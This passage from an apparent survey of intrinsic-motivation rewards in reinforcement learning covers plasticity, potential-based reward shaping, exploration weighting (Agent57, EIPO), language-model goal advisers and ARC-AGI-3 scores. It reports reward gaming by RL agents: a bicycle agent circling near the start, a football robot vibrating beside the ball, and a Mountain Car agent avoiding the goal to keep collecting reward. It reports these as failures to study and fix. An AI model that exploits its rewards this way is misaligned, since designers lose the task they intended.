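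A network can be plastic in one sense and have no plasticity in the other. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs without error, and its designer then freezes its weights so that it can't learn any more. If a fair coin decides which animal each picture shows, the network's answers still depend entirely on what it observes, and its behavioural plasticity is 1 bit per picture. But if the designer swaps the two labels, the network gets every picture wrong from then on, because it can't learn the new labels, so it has no plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' sense.

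Abel and colleagues offer a variant that comes closer. It treats the agent as choosing a new policy at each step and measures the directed information from observations to policies. The frozen network scores zero because its policy never changes. However, a network could still score high if its weights kept shifting with the data but its answers didn't improve. A researcher would therefore need to test performance separately to know whether a change in policy is learning.

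Abel traces the term "plasticity" to the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that a plastic structure gives way to outside influences, but only gradually. The copying agent gives way immediately, since each press depends only on the latest light, and it has the highest plasticity its situation allows under this measure. James's condition that the change be gradual concerns stability, which a learning system needs to avoid overwriting old knowledge with new. Abel and colleagues believe their framework can also express this trade-off between stability and plasticity, but leave the details to later work.

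### Using plasticity as a reward

An agent could in principle be rewarded for plasticity, as it can be for empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, work out how to find the best policy for such a reward. A *Bellman equation* splits the value of a situation into the reward for the next step and the discounted value of everything after it. Theirs is

V(s, a) = max over π of the average of [log₂ (π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

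The agent takes action a in state s, reaches state s′, and then takes action a′ according to its policy π. The probability q(a′ | s, a) is what an observer would assign to a′ before seeing s′, averaged over the possible next states. The logarithm is positive if a′ is more likely in s′ than the observer expected.

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two states comes next. An agent that goes left in one state and right in the other has π = 1 and q = 1/2, so its reward is 1 bit. An agent that always goes left has π = 1 and q = 1, so its reward is 0. If the next state is certain, π and q are equal and every policy has a reward of 0.

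Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single set of values, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, which is less than 1. They also show that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Their proof treats q as fixed, although q depends on the policy. The conclusion still holds because, when the next-state probabilities are fixed, mutual information is a convex function of the policy, so some deterministic policy maximizes it.

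The calculation takes a lot of computation because every choice of action changes q, so the agent can't choose its action for each possible next state separately. With 4 actions and 10 possible next states, there are about a million combinations. A technique from the knapsack problem (how best to fill a bag of limited capacity) lets the program merge combinations that give the same q. If the 10 states are equally likely, only 286 different values of q remain.

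They tested the equation in three small worlds whose rules the program knew, with no task reward:

- In a world with two states and two actions, the agent settled at about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.
- On a five-lane road, the agent could steer left, steer right or go straight, while a random wind pushed it one lane to either side or not at all. The value of trying to leave the road was lowest, because the agent would end up in the outer lane whatever the wind did.
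- In a 5-by-7 grid, one bridge led to a room where every action sent the agent to a random cell, and another led to a room where it could move freely. The agent headed for the random room.

Zero empowerment in the first world is expected, because the policy is deterministic. The 0.92 bits are harder to explain. One of the two states always has a predictable successor, and the agent can't avoid visiting it, so directed information can be at most 0.69 bits per step. If 0.92 is a rate per step, it must be a measure of something simpler, perhaps how well the current state predicts the current action. Lucas and Precup note a discrepancy between their equation and the original definition, because policies with the same value in their equation had different total plasticity. One difference is that their reward depends only on the previous state and action, while directed information depends on all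 earlier actions.

The grid shows why plasticity is a poor reward on its own. In the random room, the agent learns nothing more once it knows the odds, but it keeps earning reward by basing each move on a random cell. This is the noisy-TV problem again, except that the agent must also react to the noise.

Lucas and Precup are motivated by the idea, which they attribute to Abel and colleagues, that an agent that has to keep learning needs both plasticity and empowerment above some critical level. They don't propose that agents should maximise plasticity alone. An agent that only had to reach a minimum level of plasticity would have less reason to seek out noise than one rewarded for plasticity without limit, but nobody has yet established what that level should be, and the agent could still reach it by reacting to noise. Lucas and Precup leave for later work a version that learns from samples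 with neural networks and one that balances plasticity against empowerment and a task reward.

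## Shaping rewards that leave the task unchanged

An agent with an intrinsic bonus maximises the sum of that bonus and the task reward, so the policy it learns may not be the best one for the task. Lowering the bonus's weight β reduces this risk but also weakens the bonus. Alternatively, the designer can give the bonus in a form that never changes which policy is best, however large the bonus is.

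### A checkpoint worth circling

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal that gives a task reward of 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every entry to a checkpoint on the way. By stepping out and back in, the robot can collect this bonus every second step. With γ = 0.9, its return from the first entry onwards is

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

If the robot instead enters the checkpoint once and reaches the goal on the next step, its return is only 1.9, so the best policy under the total reward is to circle the checkpoint forever.

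Agents have learned to collect shaping rewards without completing the task. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent on a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles near the start. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a passage that gives the circles' radius as 20 to 50 metres. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) also mentions a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

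### Charging for the way back

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *shaping potential*, which has nothing to do with potential empowerment. A step from s to s′ then pays

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering the checkpoint gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving it gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel, so the robot gains nothing from the loop, however often it repeats it.

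The same cancellation occurs on every path. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same discount, so the two terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change the state it starts from. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. A policy that beats another by 0.3 without the bonus also beats it by 0.3 with the bonus, so the best policies stay the same.

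Ng and colleagues also proved that every other form of shaping reward changes the best policy in some task, so no other form is safe without further assumptions about the task.

The most helpful potential is V*(s), the highest expected task return from each state. In the maze with 20 moves to the exit and γ = 0.9, the starting cell has a potential of 0.135 and the next cell 0.150. The right first move earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.150 − 0.135 = 0, while falling into a pit earns −0.135. The agent learns of each mistake immediately, rather than only after it first reaches the exit. If it starts by rating every move at zero and always picks the highest-rated one, it makes each of the 60 possible wrong moves at most once. But a designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, so in practice designers guess a potential, for example from the distance to the goal.

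Potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent a better first guess of its return. Many agents learn *Q-values*, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start higher by the potential.

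### Why intrinsic rewards need more than this

A novelty bonus for a cell may be 1 on the first visit and 0.5 on the fourth. A fixed potential for each cell cannot produce this bonus, because the bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its state. Later researchers extended the proof to potentials that change over time, but a designer would still have to find one whose changes match the bonus.

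The other obstacle is that attempts end. After N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the agent finishes. Suppose every attempt lasts at most ten steps, the robot can reach the goal on the tenth, and the checkpoint has a potential of 2. Reaching the goal gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Ending on the checkpoint gives 0.9¹⁰ × 2, or about 0.70, so the robot prefers the checkpoint. In 2017 Grześ removed this incentive by setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, which makes the first term zero wherever the agent finishes.

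Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced this rule with a more general *boundary condition*. At every step t, the average of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

must be the same whatever action the agent takes at that step. The two terms can each depend on the action, as long as their dependence cancels. This leaves room for potentials that vary with the agent's whole history.

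### Repaying the bonus

Their method, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), gives the intrinsic reward as usual until the last step, then subtracts the discounted total, scaled up to offset the discounting of that last step. Suppose an attempt has four steps, γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first three. Their discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The intrinsic reward on the last step is then −2.71/0.9³, or about −3.72, which discounts to −2.71.

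This satisfies the boundary condition because the final penalty cancels every bonus the agent receives from now on. The rest of the penalty comes from earlier bonuses, which the agent's next action can't change. The agent doesn't need to know any potential in advance, since it only has to keep a running total of its bonuses.

A bonus that always adds up to zero works only because the agent takes time to learn that later penalties cancel the early rewards. A new agent learns about the immediate reward for entering an unfamiliar room long before it connects that reward with a penalty hundreds of steps later. In the meantime, it visits the room and may find the task reward.

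The penalty can also teach the agent to avoid the places where attempts end, including the goal. This happens because novelty bonuses are always positive, which makes the penalty at the last step large. A *normalised* version subtracts the average from each bonus, which brings the expected penalty to about zero.

PBIM requires that no bonus depend on what the agent does later. Forbes and colleagues say that this excludes most rewards based on empowerment. This is true of effective empowerment, which depends on the agent's later behaviour. Potential empowerment does not depend on that behaviour, so a designer who could calculate it could use it as a shaping potential. The agent would then gain reward on entering a doorway and lose reward on leaving it, instead of collecting more the longer it stayed.

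In the longer paper, Forbes and colleagues extend PBIM to *generalised reward matching* (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus from the agent's reward. The designer must deduct each bonus exactly once, and never before the agent receives it. The paper tests schedules with a fixed delay of D steps. At D = 0, the deduction cancels the bonus immediately. At D = 10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a bonus of 1 loses 2.87 ten steps later. If D is longer than the attempt, GRM is the same as PBIM.

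They also claim that any potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can take this form. This is not quite true, because matched rewards always total zero over an attempt, while ordinary shaping totals −Φ(s₀). The error is harmless because the agent can't change this difference.

### A locked door and a cliff

The main test was DoorKey, a grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent sees only part of the grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The bonus for visiting a square was α/n, where n is the number of visits to that square during the attempt.

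This bonus can reward dawdling. At α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step costs 0.005, while lingering on a square for a second step pays 0.01. At α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the delay costs 0.01 and lingering pays only 0.0025. Forbes and colleagues tried both settings and a third with a still larger bonus, α = 0.025. The results for the largest bonus were as follows:

| Reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per attempt afterwards |
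|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | 634.8 |
| Bonus as it stands | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the unmodified bonus, the agent reached the goal, but its route was more than 50% longer than those found by the best methods. Offsetting the bonus with a penalty one or ten steps later removed nearly all of the extra length. PBIM without normalisation had the same theoretical guarantee, but the agent learned nothing. This may be because, at γ = 0.995, a bonus given on the first step of a 640-step attempt leads to a penalty about 25 times as large at the end.

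With the smallest bonus, the agent did well under every scheme, taking 36 to 37 steps per attempt. Training converged in 1.46 million steps with the unmodified bonus, 1.67 million with normalised PBIM and 2.95 million with no bonus. Repayment is therefore most useful when the bonus is large enough to distort the task. The figures seem to come from one training run per method, with 16 copies of the grid in parallel, so small differences between them mean little.

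In a second test, the agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. An agent without a bonus solved this easy task in about 500 attempts. With random network distillation, tuned so that the bonus would not fade, the agent took about 4,000 attempts and settled on a longer route. The three normalised methods learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus. But only the agent without a bonus and the two with D = 1 took the shortest route in every final test, even though all the repayment methods preserve the optimum in theory.

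### Learning as a decision problem

PBIM makes the bonuses cancel out within each attempt. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object that this makes no sense for a bonus that represents knowledge, since what an agent learns in one attempt is still useful in the next. They start instead from how an ideal learner would explore.

Their framework is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (BAMDP), an idea from the 1950s and 1960s. The agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, but assigns a probability to each. Its situation consists of its physical state s and its history h, everything it has seen and done. Each action changes both. A learning algorithm is then a policy for this larger problem, and the best algorithm is the one with the highest expected return while it learns.

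In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 at each step. Moving to a nearby bush or back again costs 5. With a probability of 10% the bush gives 150 at each step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar finds out only by trying to eat there. With γ = 0.95, its options are as follows:

| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Eat the weed for ever | 420 |
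| Move to the bush and stay there, whatever happens | 280 |
| Try the bush, then stay if there is food and go back if not | 600 |

The return from the weed is 21/0.05 = 420. The calculation for the last row starts with a caterpillar that has just arrived at the bush. If there is food, its return is 150/0.05 = 3,000. If there isn't, it wastes a step, loses 5 going back and then eats the weed forever, for a total return of 374. The average of the two returns, weighted 10% and 90%, is 637. Discounting this by one step and subtracting the penalty for the journey to the bush leaves 600.

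Many common algorithms compare only fixed plans, ignoring anything they might learn later. Such an algorithm values the weed at 420 and the bush at 280, so it never leaves the weed. Even if it were placed on the bush, it would value a first bite there at about 389 instead of 637 (the paper prints 369, but its formula gives 389). A bonus for trying the bush can correct this underestimate.

The best learner doesn't always explore, though. At γ = 0.8, eating the weed forever is worth 105 and trying the bush is worth only about 100.5, so a caterpillar that discounts the future this heavily should keep eating the weed.

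### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is the expected return available from the agent's present state, given only its initial beliefs. The *value of information* is the gain in expected return that comes from what the agent has learned so far:

V*(s, h) = value of information + value of opportunity

For the caterpillar, the value of opportunity is 600 on the weed and 637 on the bush. Once the caterpillar has found food on the bush, its situation is worth 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If it has found none, its situation is worth 394 and the value of information is −243. The average is about +18, because the caterpillar no longer has to spend a step finding out. The value of information is negative for an empty bush even though the caterpillar is better off knowing that the bush is empty.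 For any single discovery, the definition combines how useful the fact is with whether it is good news, so only the average shows what finding out was worth in advance.

A bonus helps if it makes up for a value that the agent underestimates, and misleads if it tracks that value badly. The table applies this test to several common rewards:

| Reward | Value it stands for | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
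| Prediction error | Information | The outcome is random, as on a noisy TV |
| Visit counts | Information | New states are useless, as on a TV with endless new channels |
| Information gain | Information | Much of what the agent can learn has no bearing on the task |
| Bonus for varied actions | Information | The bonus is so large that the agent acts too erratically to get anywhere |
| Penalty for surprise | Low opportunity in unpredictable places | Unpredictable places are harmless |
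| Closeness to a goal, or points scored | Opportunity | The agent can score without doing the task |

A penalty for surprise suits a self-driving car that should keep away from erratic drivers. But if the penalty also covered the changing advertisements in Times Square, the car would make pointless detours to avoid them. A reward for unlocking a subtask for the first time, such as collecting wood in Crafter, reflects both the value of learning how to get wood and the value of having some.

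Lidayan and colleagues place empowerment in both categories too. They interpret the first term in its formula, the entropy of the agent's actions, as encouragement to try different actions, which can provide information. They interpret the second term, the uncertainty about those actions that remains once the outcome is known, as a sign of places with little opportunity, because an agent that is trapped or dead can no longer affect what happens. This explains why Mohamed and Rezende's agent walled itself off from lava, even though that left it less room.

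The warning about danger is convincing, but the link to information is weaker. An agent can keep varying its actions forever without learning anything, as in Viteri and colleagues' example of a display whose workings the agent already knows. Nobody can calculate either value in a large environment. The split helps a designer work out why a bonus fails, but choosing a better one still requires knowledge of the task.

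### A guarantee for learning algorithms

Lidayan and colleagues then attach a potential φ to the history instead of the state:

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Almost any bonus can be written in this form, because φ can measure anything the agent has seen or learned. The form's guarantees depend on whether the designer wants a good learning algorithm or a good final policy.

In *meta-learning*, an outer program tries out learning algorithms on many tasks and gradually improves them. The outer program receives the bonus, while the learning algorithm receives only task rewards. Lidayan and colleagues prove that any shaping reward of this form leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. The proof uses the same telescoping sum, which leaves only the potential of the initial history. Any other bonus favours a worse algorithm on some set of tasks. If an algorithm's shaped return is within some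 margin of the best possible shaped return, its real return is within the same margin of the best possible real return.

They tested this on a choice between two slot machines, one paying 10% of the time and the other 90%, in random order. Each learner had ten pulls. Without a bonus, the outer program began with learners that switched machines too much and only slowly found better ones. The researchers set φ to the number of pulls on the first machine to pay out, which encourages the learner to keep pulling that machine. Over ten training runs with the bonus, the outer program found good learners sooner and still reached the best strategy.

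When they used the same number directly as a reward, the outer program settled on a learner that kept pulling a machine that paid out on the first pull, however badly it did afterwards. The direct reward made this the best strategy, even though there is a 10% chance that a machine that pays out on the first pull is the worse one.

### A guarantee for final policies

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the goal is to find a good policy for one environment, shaping rewards with a potential φ that depends on the agent's history can change which policy is best. Suppose φ is the agent's latest prediction error, which is high in front of a noisy television and drops when the agent looks away. The agent can then gain reward by ending every episode in front of the screen.

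Lidayan and colleagues prove that the problem eventually disappears if φ is *bounded* and *monotone*, meaning that it has an upper limit and never falls during training. For example, a potential that starts at 0 and can't exceed 100 can rise by 1 or more at most 100 times. After the last such rise, no policy the agent follows can gain as much as 1 from the bonus in an attempt. The same argument works for any margin, however small. Once the bonus has faded to that margin, a policy that is best under the total reward earns a task reward within that margin of the best possible.

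The researchers illustrate this with a row of 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers that the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried 50 levers gets a bonus of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for trying a new one and 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 for repeating an old one. The new lever is better by 0.9, however many levers the agent has tried. Once it has tried all 100, every pull gets the same bonus, −10. In 32 runs, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still converged on the rewarding lever. With a bonus for varied pulls, it kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

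This example also shows why the proof needs all attempts to be equally long. An agent that loses 10 with every further pull would want to end the attempt early if it could. The solution is to calculate the total bonus the agent would have received over the missing steps and add it at the end.

A larger difficulty is that the theorem sets no limit on how long the bonus matters. A count of 100 levers soon reaches its maximum, but a count of the distinct screens in a video game might keep rising through any realistic amount of training.

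### Rocking a car out of a valley

Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. It can't drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step costs 1, and an attempt ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways to reward the car's distance from the bottom, each over ten runs:

- Paid directly, the reward made the car climb higher early in training, but it then learned to avoid the goal so that it could go on collecting.
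- As an ordinary potential on the car's position, distance preserved the optimum but didn't help. The researchers suggest that this was because the car had to pay back the bonus each time it rolled down.
- As a potential based on the greatest distance so far in training, it helped the car to explore further and reach the goal sooner, without changing the best final policy.

The car's greatest distance so far can't fall, and the width of the valley limits it, so it meets both conditions. The car no longer loses its bonus when it rolls back to gain momentum. This illustrates the split well, because an agent that has found out how to get high on the wrong slope has learned something useful, even though the car may be no closer to success there.

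### Repairing curiosity

The intrinsic curiosity module rewards prediction errors, which can rise and fall without limit, so it doesn't meet the conditions. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with the sum of two potentials. The first depends on the state and is a fixed model's error in predicting features of that state, as in random network distillation. The second depends on the history and is the best accuracy that the agent's world model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. A designer can update the fixed model and the test cases occasionally, but only between attempts.

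Neither part of the reward gives the agent a reason to stay with a noisy television. A state potential adds reward when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, and the model's accuracy can't keep rising on random images.

They tested this in a row of eight states, with the start at one end, the task reward at the other, and a noisy television near the start. When the original kind of bonus had a large enough weight, a simple agent reliably learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. With the repaired version, the agent found the reward sooner than with no bonus, and each of the two potentials also helped on its own.

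The test shows that the repair removes the harm, but it is weak evidence that the repaired bonus helps exploration. The researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, with an error of 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four. These errors represent an agent that already knows the area around the start, but they also make the potential rise towards the task reward, which is help that an agent in an unfamiliar world would not have.

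### When the right optimum is not enough

These theorems all concern which policy is best, and none guarantees that the agent will find it sooner. A potential that is highest in the corner furthest from the exit preserves the best policies just as well as one that is highest at the exit. But the first potential rewards the agent for moving toward that corner, and unlearning this may take longer than learning with no bonus.

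Shaping can fail to help even when better states have higher potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its usefulness also depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the task rewards, and that adding a constant to every potential can improve it. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to every potential lowers the reward for each step by 1, and subtracting 10 raises it by 1. Neither shift changes which states have higher potential. But if the agent rates untried actions at zero, lower rewards make the actions it has tried look worse than the untried ones, so it tries more new actions. Higher rewards can make it repeat the first action it tried.

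In a follow-up study, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*: PBIM, GRM and an older method that fades the bonus to zero during training. None did better than random network distillation with no protection. PBIM never scored, because its final penalty becomes very large in long games. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps would lead to a final penalty of about 23,000. Lidayan and colleagues tested their own method on nothing larger than Mountain Car, so it has not yet been tested on a game this difficult.

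Forbes and colleagues think the earlier methods, PBIM and GRM, are stricter than necessary. Both require the total bonus to be the same whatever the agent does next, although a bonus can favour a worse action without making it the best one. Their method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise make a worse action the best one. Suppose action A has a task return of 1.0 and action B has 0.8, and they lead to future bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2. A's total is still higher, at 1.1 to 1.0, so ADOPS changes nothing. If B's bonus were 0.5, B's total would be higher, at 1.3 to 1.1, and ADOPS would cut B's bonus by slightly more than 0.2.

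ADOPS reportedly beat random network distillation alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also works in tasks that never end and doesn't require the bonus to be independent of later actions. However, the proof for the ideal version uses the true returns of each action. A real agent must rely on its own estimates, which are least accurate before it has found much task reward, when it most needs to explore.

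## Setting the strength of exploration and guiding it from outside

A shaping potential keeps a bonus from changing the best policy. A designer who adds the bonus directly to the task reward lacks this guarantee and must limit the distortion through β, the weight of the bonus. The best weight depends on the task and can change during training, since an agent that has just found the exit needs less exploration than one still looking for it.

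### Fixed and fading weights

The simplest approach is to train the agent several times with different values of β and keep the best result. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried this on a selection of Atari games with the random network distillation (RND) bonus. No single strength helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the task reward raised scores in *James Bond* but lowered them in *Yars' Revenge*. The best setting was also hard to guess. *James Bond* is considered easy to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

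A designer can instead start with a high β and lower it on a schedule, for example in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a million steps. In the Atari tests, lowering the bonus over time worked better than keeping it fixed. But the schedule doesn't adjust to what the agent finds. An agent that needs 1.2 million steps to reach its first reward loses the bonus before then, and one that needs only 10,000 keeps exploring long after it has something to exploit.

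More recent results are mixed. Garg and colleagues' fading empowerment bonus helped on some tasks, but in Forbes and colleagues' tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, fading did no better than plain RND.

Changing β is easier if the agent predicts its task return and its bonus return separately, as the original RND agent did in 2018. Suppose an action has a predicted task return of 0.5 and a predicted bonus return of 8. The action is worth 1.3 at β = 0.1 and 0.58 at β = 0.01. The agent can switch between these values immediately, whereas an agent that predicts only the sum would have to relearn its prediction. The new value is only approximate at first, because a different β changes what the agent does later and so changes both returns.

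### Choosing among exploration strengths

*Agent57* (2020) describes a DeepMind agent that learns a family of policies, each with its own β and discount factor. The policies range from one with β = 0, which pursues only the game score, to one that gets a large bonus for novelty. Before each attempt, a selector picks one of them, favouring those with the best recent game scores and occasionally trying the others in case they have improved. Because the choice depends only on game scores, the selector stops favouring an exploratory policy that doesn't lead to points.

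Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but it needed a lot of play to do so. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 on the game *Alien* after one billion frames and 252,900 after 90 billion (about 48 years of continuous play). The paper's own agent, MEME, which built on Agent57, scored about 83,700 after one billion frames. Both agents combined many changes, so the scores don't show how much the choice of exploration strength contributed.

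### A limit on lost task reward

Chen and colleagues developed another method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization* (EIPO), which trains two policies together. The task policy maximises only the task reward. The mixed policy maximises the task reward plus the bonus, but must obtain as much task reward as the task policy. Ideally, the mixed policy would have to match the best possible task policy, but that policy's reward is unknown, so EIPO uses the task policy it has trained so far.

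A number α (alpha), which is zero or positive, enforces the limit. The mixed policy's reward at each step is

(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

so the bonus has a relative weight of 1/(1 + α). At α = 0 the two rewards count equally, and at α = 9 the bonus counts for a tenth as much. The method adjusts α as follows:

new α = old α − step size × (mixed policy's task return − task policy's task return)

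Suppose the mixed policy earns 40 points, the task policy earns 50 and the step size is 0.01. The bonus is lowering the score, so α rises by 0.1 and the bonus gets less weight. If the mixed policy later earns 60, α falls by 0.1 and the agent explores more.

The two policies take turns collecting experience. While one acts, the other learns from the data, so the task policy can learn to obtain rewards that the mixed policy discovered. This works only if the two behave similarly, so the method limits how much they can differ. Switching roles after every update made the results worse, so EIPO switches only when the policy in training stops improving.

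In a small test world, the task reward lay at the top of a map, and objects that changed place in every attempt kept a corridor at the bottom looking new. The plain RND bonus drew the agent to the corridor, and it earned less than an agent with no bonus. An agent trained with EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

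Chen and colleagues then ran at least five training runs per method on each of 61 Atari games. They calculated how likely a run with one method was to outscore a run with another on the same game. Plain RND beat an agent with no bonus only 49% of the time. EIPO beat the agent with no bonus 65% of the time and the fading bonus 59% of the time. A method that kept the two policies similar but did not limit lost task reward did not have this advantage.

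The gains came mostly from games where a bonus does harm. On the games where RND already helped, EIPO's score averaged 436 times the score with no bonus, compared with 427 times for RND with rescaled task rewards, and both averages had margins of error in the hundreds. EIPO is therefore better understood as protection against a distracting bonus than as a stronger way to explore. Its advantage was less consistent when the intrinsic curiosity module supplied the bonus, perhaps because the starting value of α and the step size suited RND. Because EIPO compares the mixed policy with the current task policy, the mixed policy can meet the limit while both are stuck far below the best possible score.

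### Goals from a language model

Tuning β changes how much an agent explores, but the bonus still determines what it looks for. In Crafter, the survival game described earlier, a novelty bonus can be as large for an odd arrangement of stones as for a first pickaxe. A language model can suggest which of the two is worth trying, because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people do with trees, stones and tools.

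*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that rewards an agent for achieving goals suggested by a language model. A program describes the agent's situation in words, for example that it is near a tree and has no wood, and the language model generates suitable goals, such as chopping the tree. After each step, the program describes what the agent has just done, and the agent gets a reward if the description is close enough in meaning to one of the goals. The language model never chooses an action, so the agent still has to learn how to chop. In Crafter and a simulator of household tidying, agents trained this way covered more sensible behaviours before they were given any task, and they usually did as well or better on later tasks.

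Other methods start from a long list of tasks and choose which ones to practise. Selecting tasks by learning progress filters out those that the agent has mastered or can't yet learn, but not those that are pointless. An agent that can collect three pieces of wood can make progress on collecting four, then five, and so on. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to select the interesting tasks from the learnable ones, given what the agent can already do. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

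In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as computer code. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it can't compare each new task with the whole archive of earlier ones. Instead, the program selects the most similar earlier tasks, and the model judges whether the new one adds anything interesting.

Even learning progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. To estimate its success rate on 10,000 goals from 20 attempts each, an agent would need 200,000 attempts, and it would have to repeat them to see which rates were rising. *MAGELLAN* (2025) avoids this by having the agent's own language model predict success from the wording of a goal, and it measures progress as the change in that prediction over time. If practice raises the predicted success at growing carrots from 20% to 50%, the prediction for growing potatoes can also rise before the agent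 has tried it. Earlier methods either struggled with so many goals or needed an expert to group them. With MAGELLAN choosing its goals, the agent mastered every goal in a large set.

### What an adviser leaves out

Guidance saves time by shortening the list of goals an agent tries, but it does harm when it leaves out the useful one. Suppose an agent draws goals at random from 1,000 possibilities, only one of which leads to the task reward. It needs 1,000 draws on average to pick that goal. If a language model cuts the list to 50 and keeps that goal, the average falls to 50. If the model leaves it out, the agent never tries it.

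The designer can guard against bad advice by letting the agent ignore the advice some of the time. If the agent uses the short list for 90% of its draws and the full list for the rest, it needs about 55 draws when the advice is good. When the advice is bad, it needs 10,000, ten times as many as with no advice, but an agent that used only the short list would never succeed.

Another option is to give the adviser's suggestions less weight when its answers are uncertain. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, found that language models were overconfident about tasks that take several steps. They ran the adviser several times on the same question, switching off random parts of its network each time, and reduced the advice's influence on the agent's policy as the answers varied more. In small grid worlds, this worked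 better than unadjusted advice or no advice. But it can't catch an error that the adviser repeats every time, and gaps in what people write about are likely to produce such errors.

MAGELLAN's predictions improve as the agent succeeds and fails, so a wrong first guess about a goal need not last. Experience can't correct OMNI's judgement of which tasks are interesting in this way, because no result in the game could show that a task was boring.

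### Unfamiliar games without a bonus

A language model can also explore for itself. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this directly. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out both how each game behaves and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The models get no count bonus or curiosity reward while they play, so any exploring they do comes from their earlier training and what they have seen so far in the game.

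The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

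This rule penalises exhaustive search. In the 2025 preview, the number of completed levels came first and the number of actions only broke ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a single preview game could run to 96,000 steps, which left plenty of room for exhaustive search.

The highest scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
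|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official release test |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not specified in the list |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not specified in the list |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not specified in the list |

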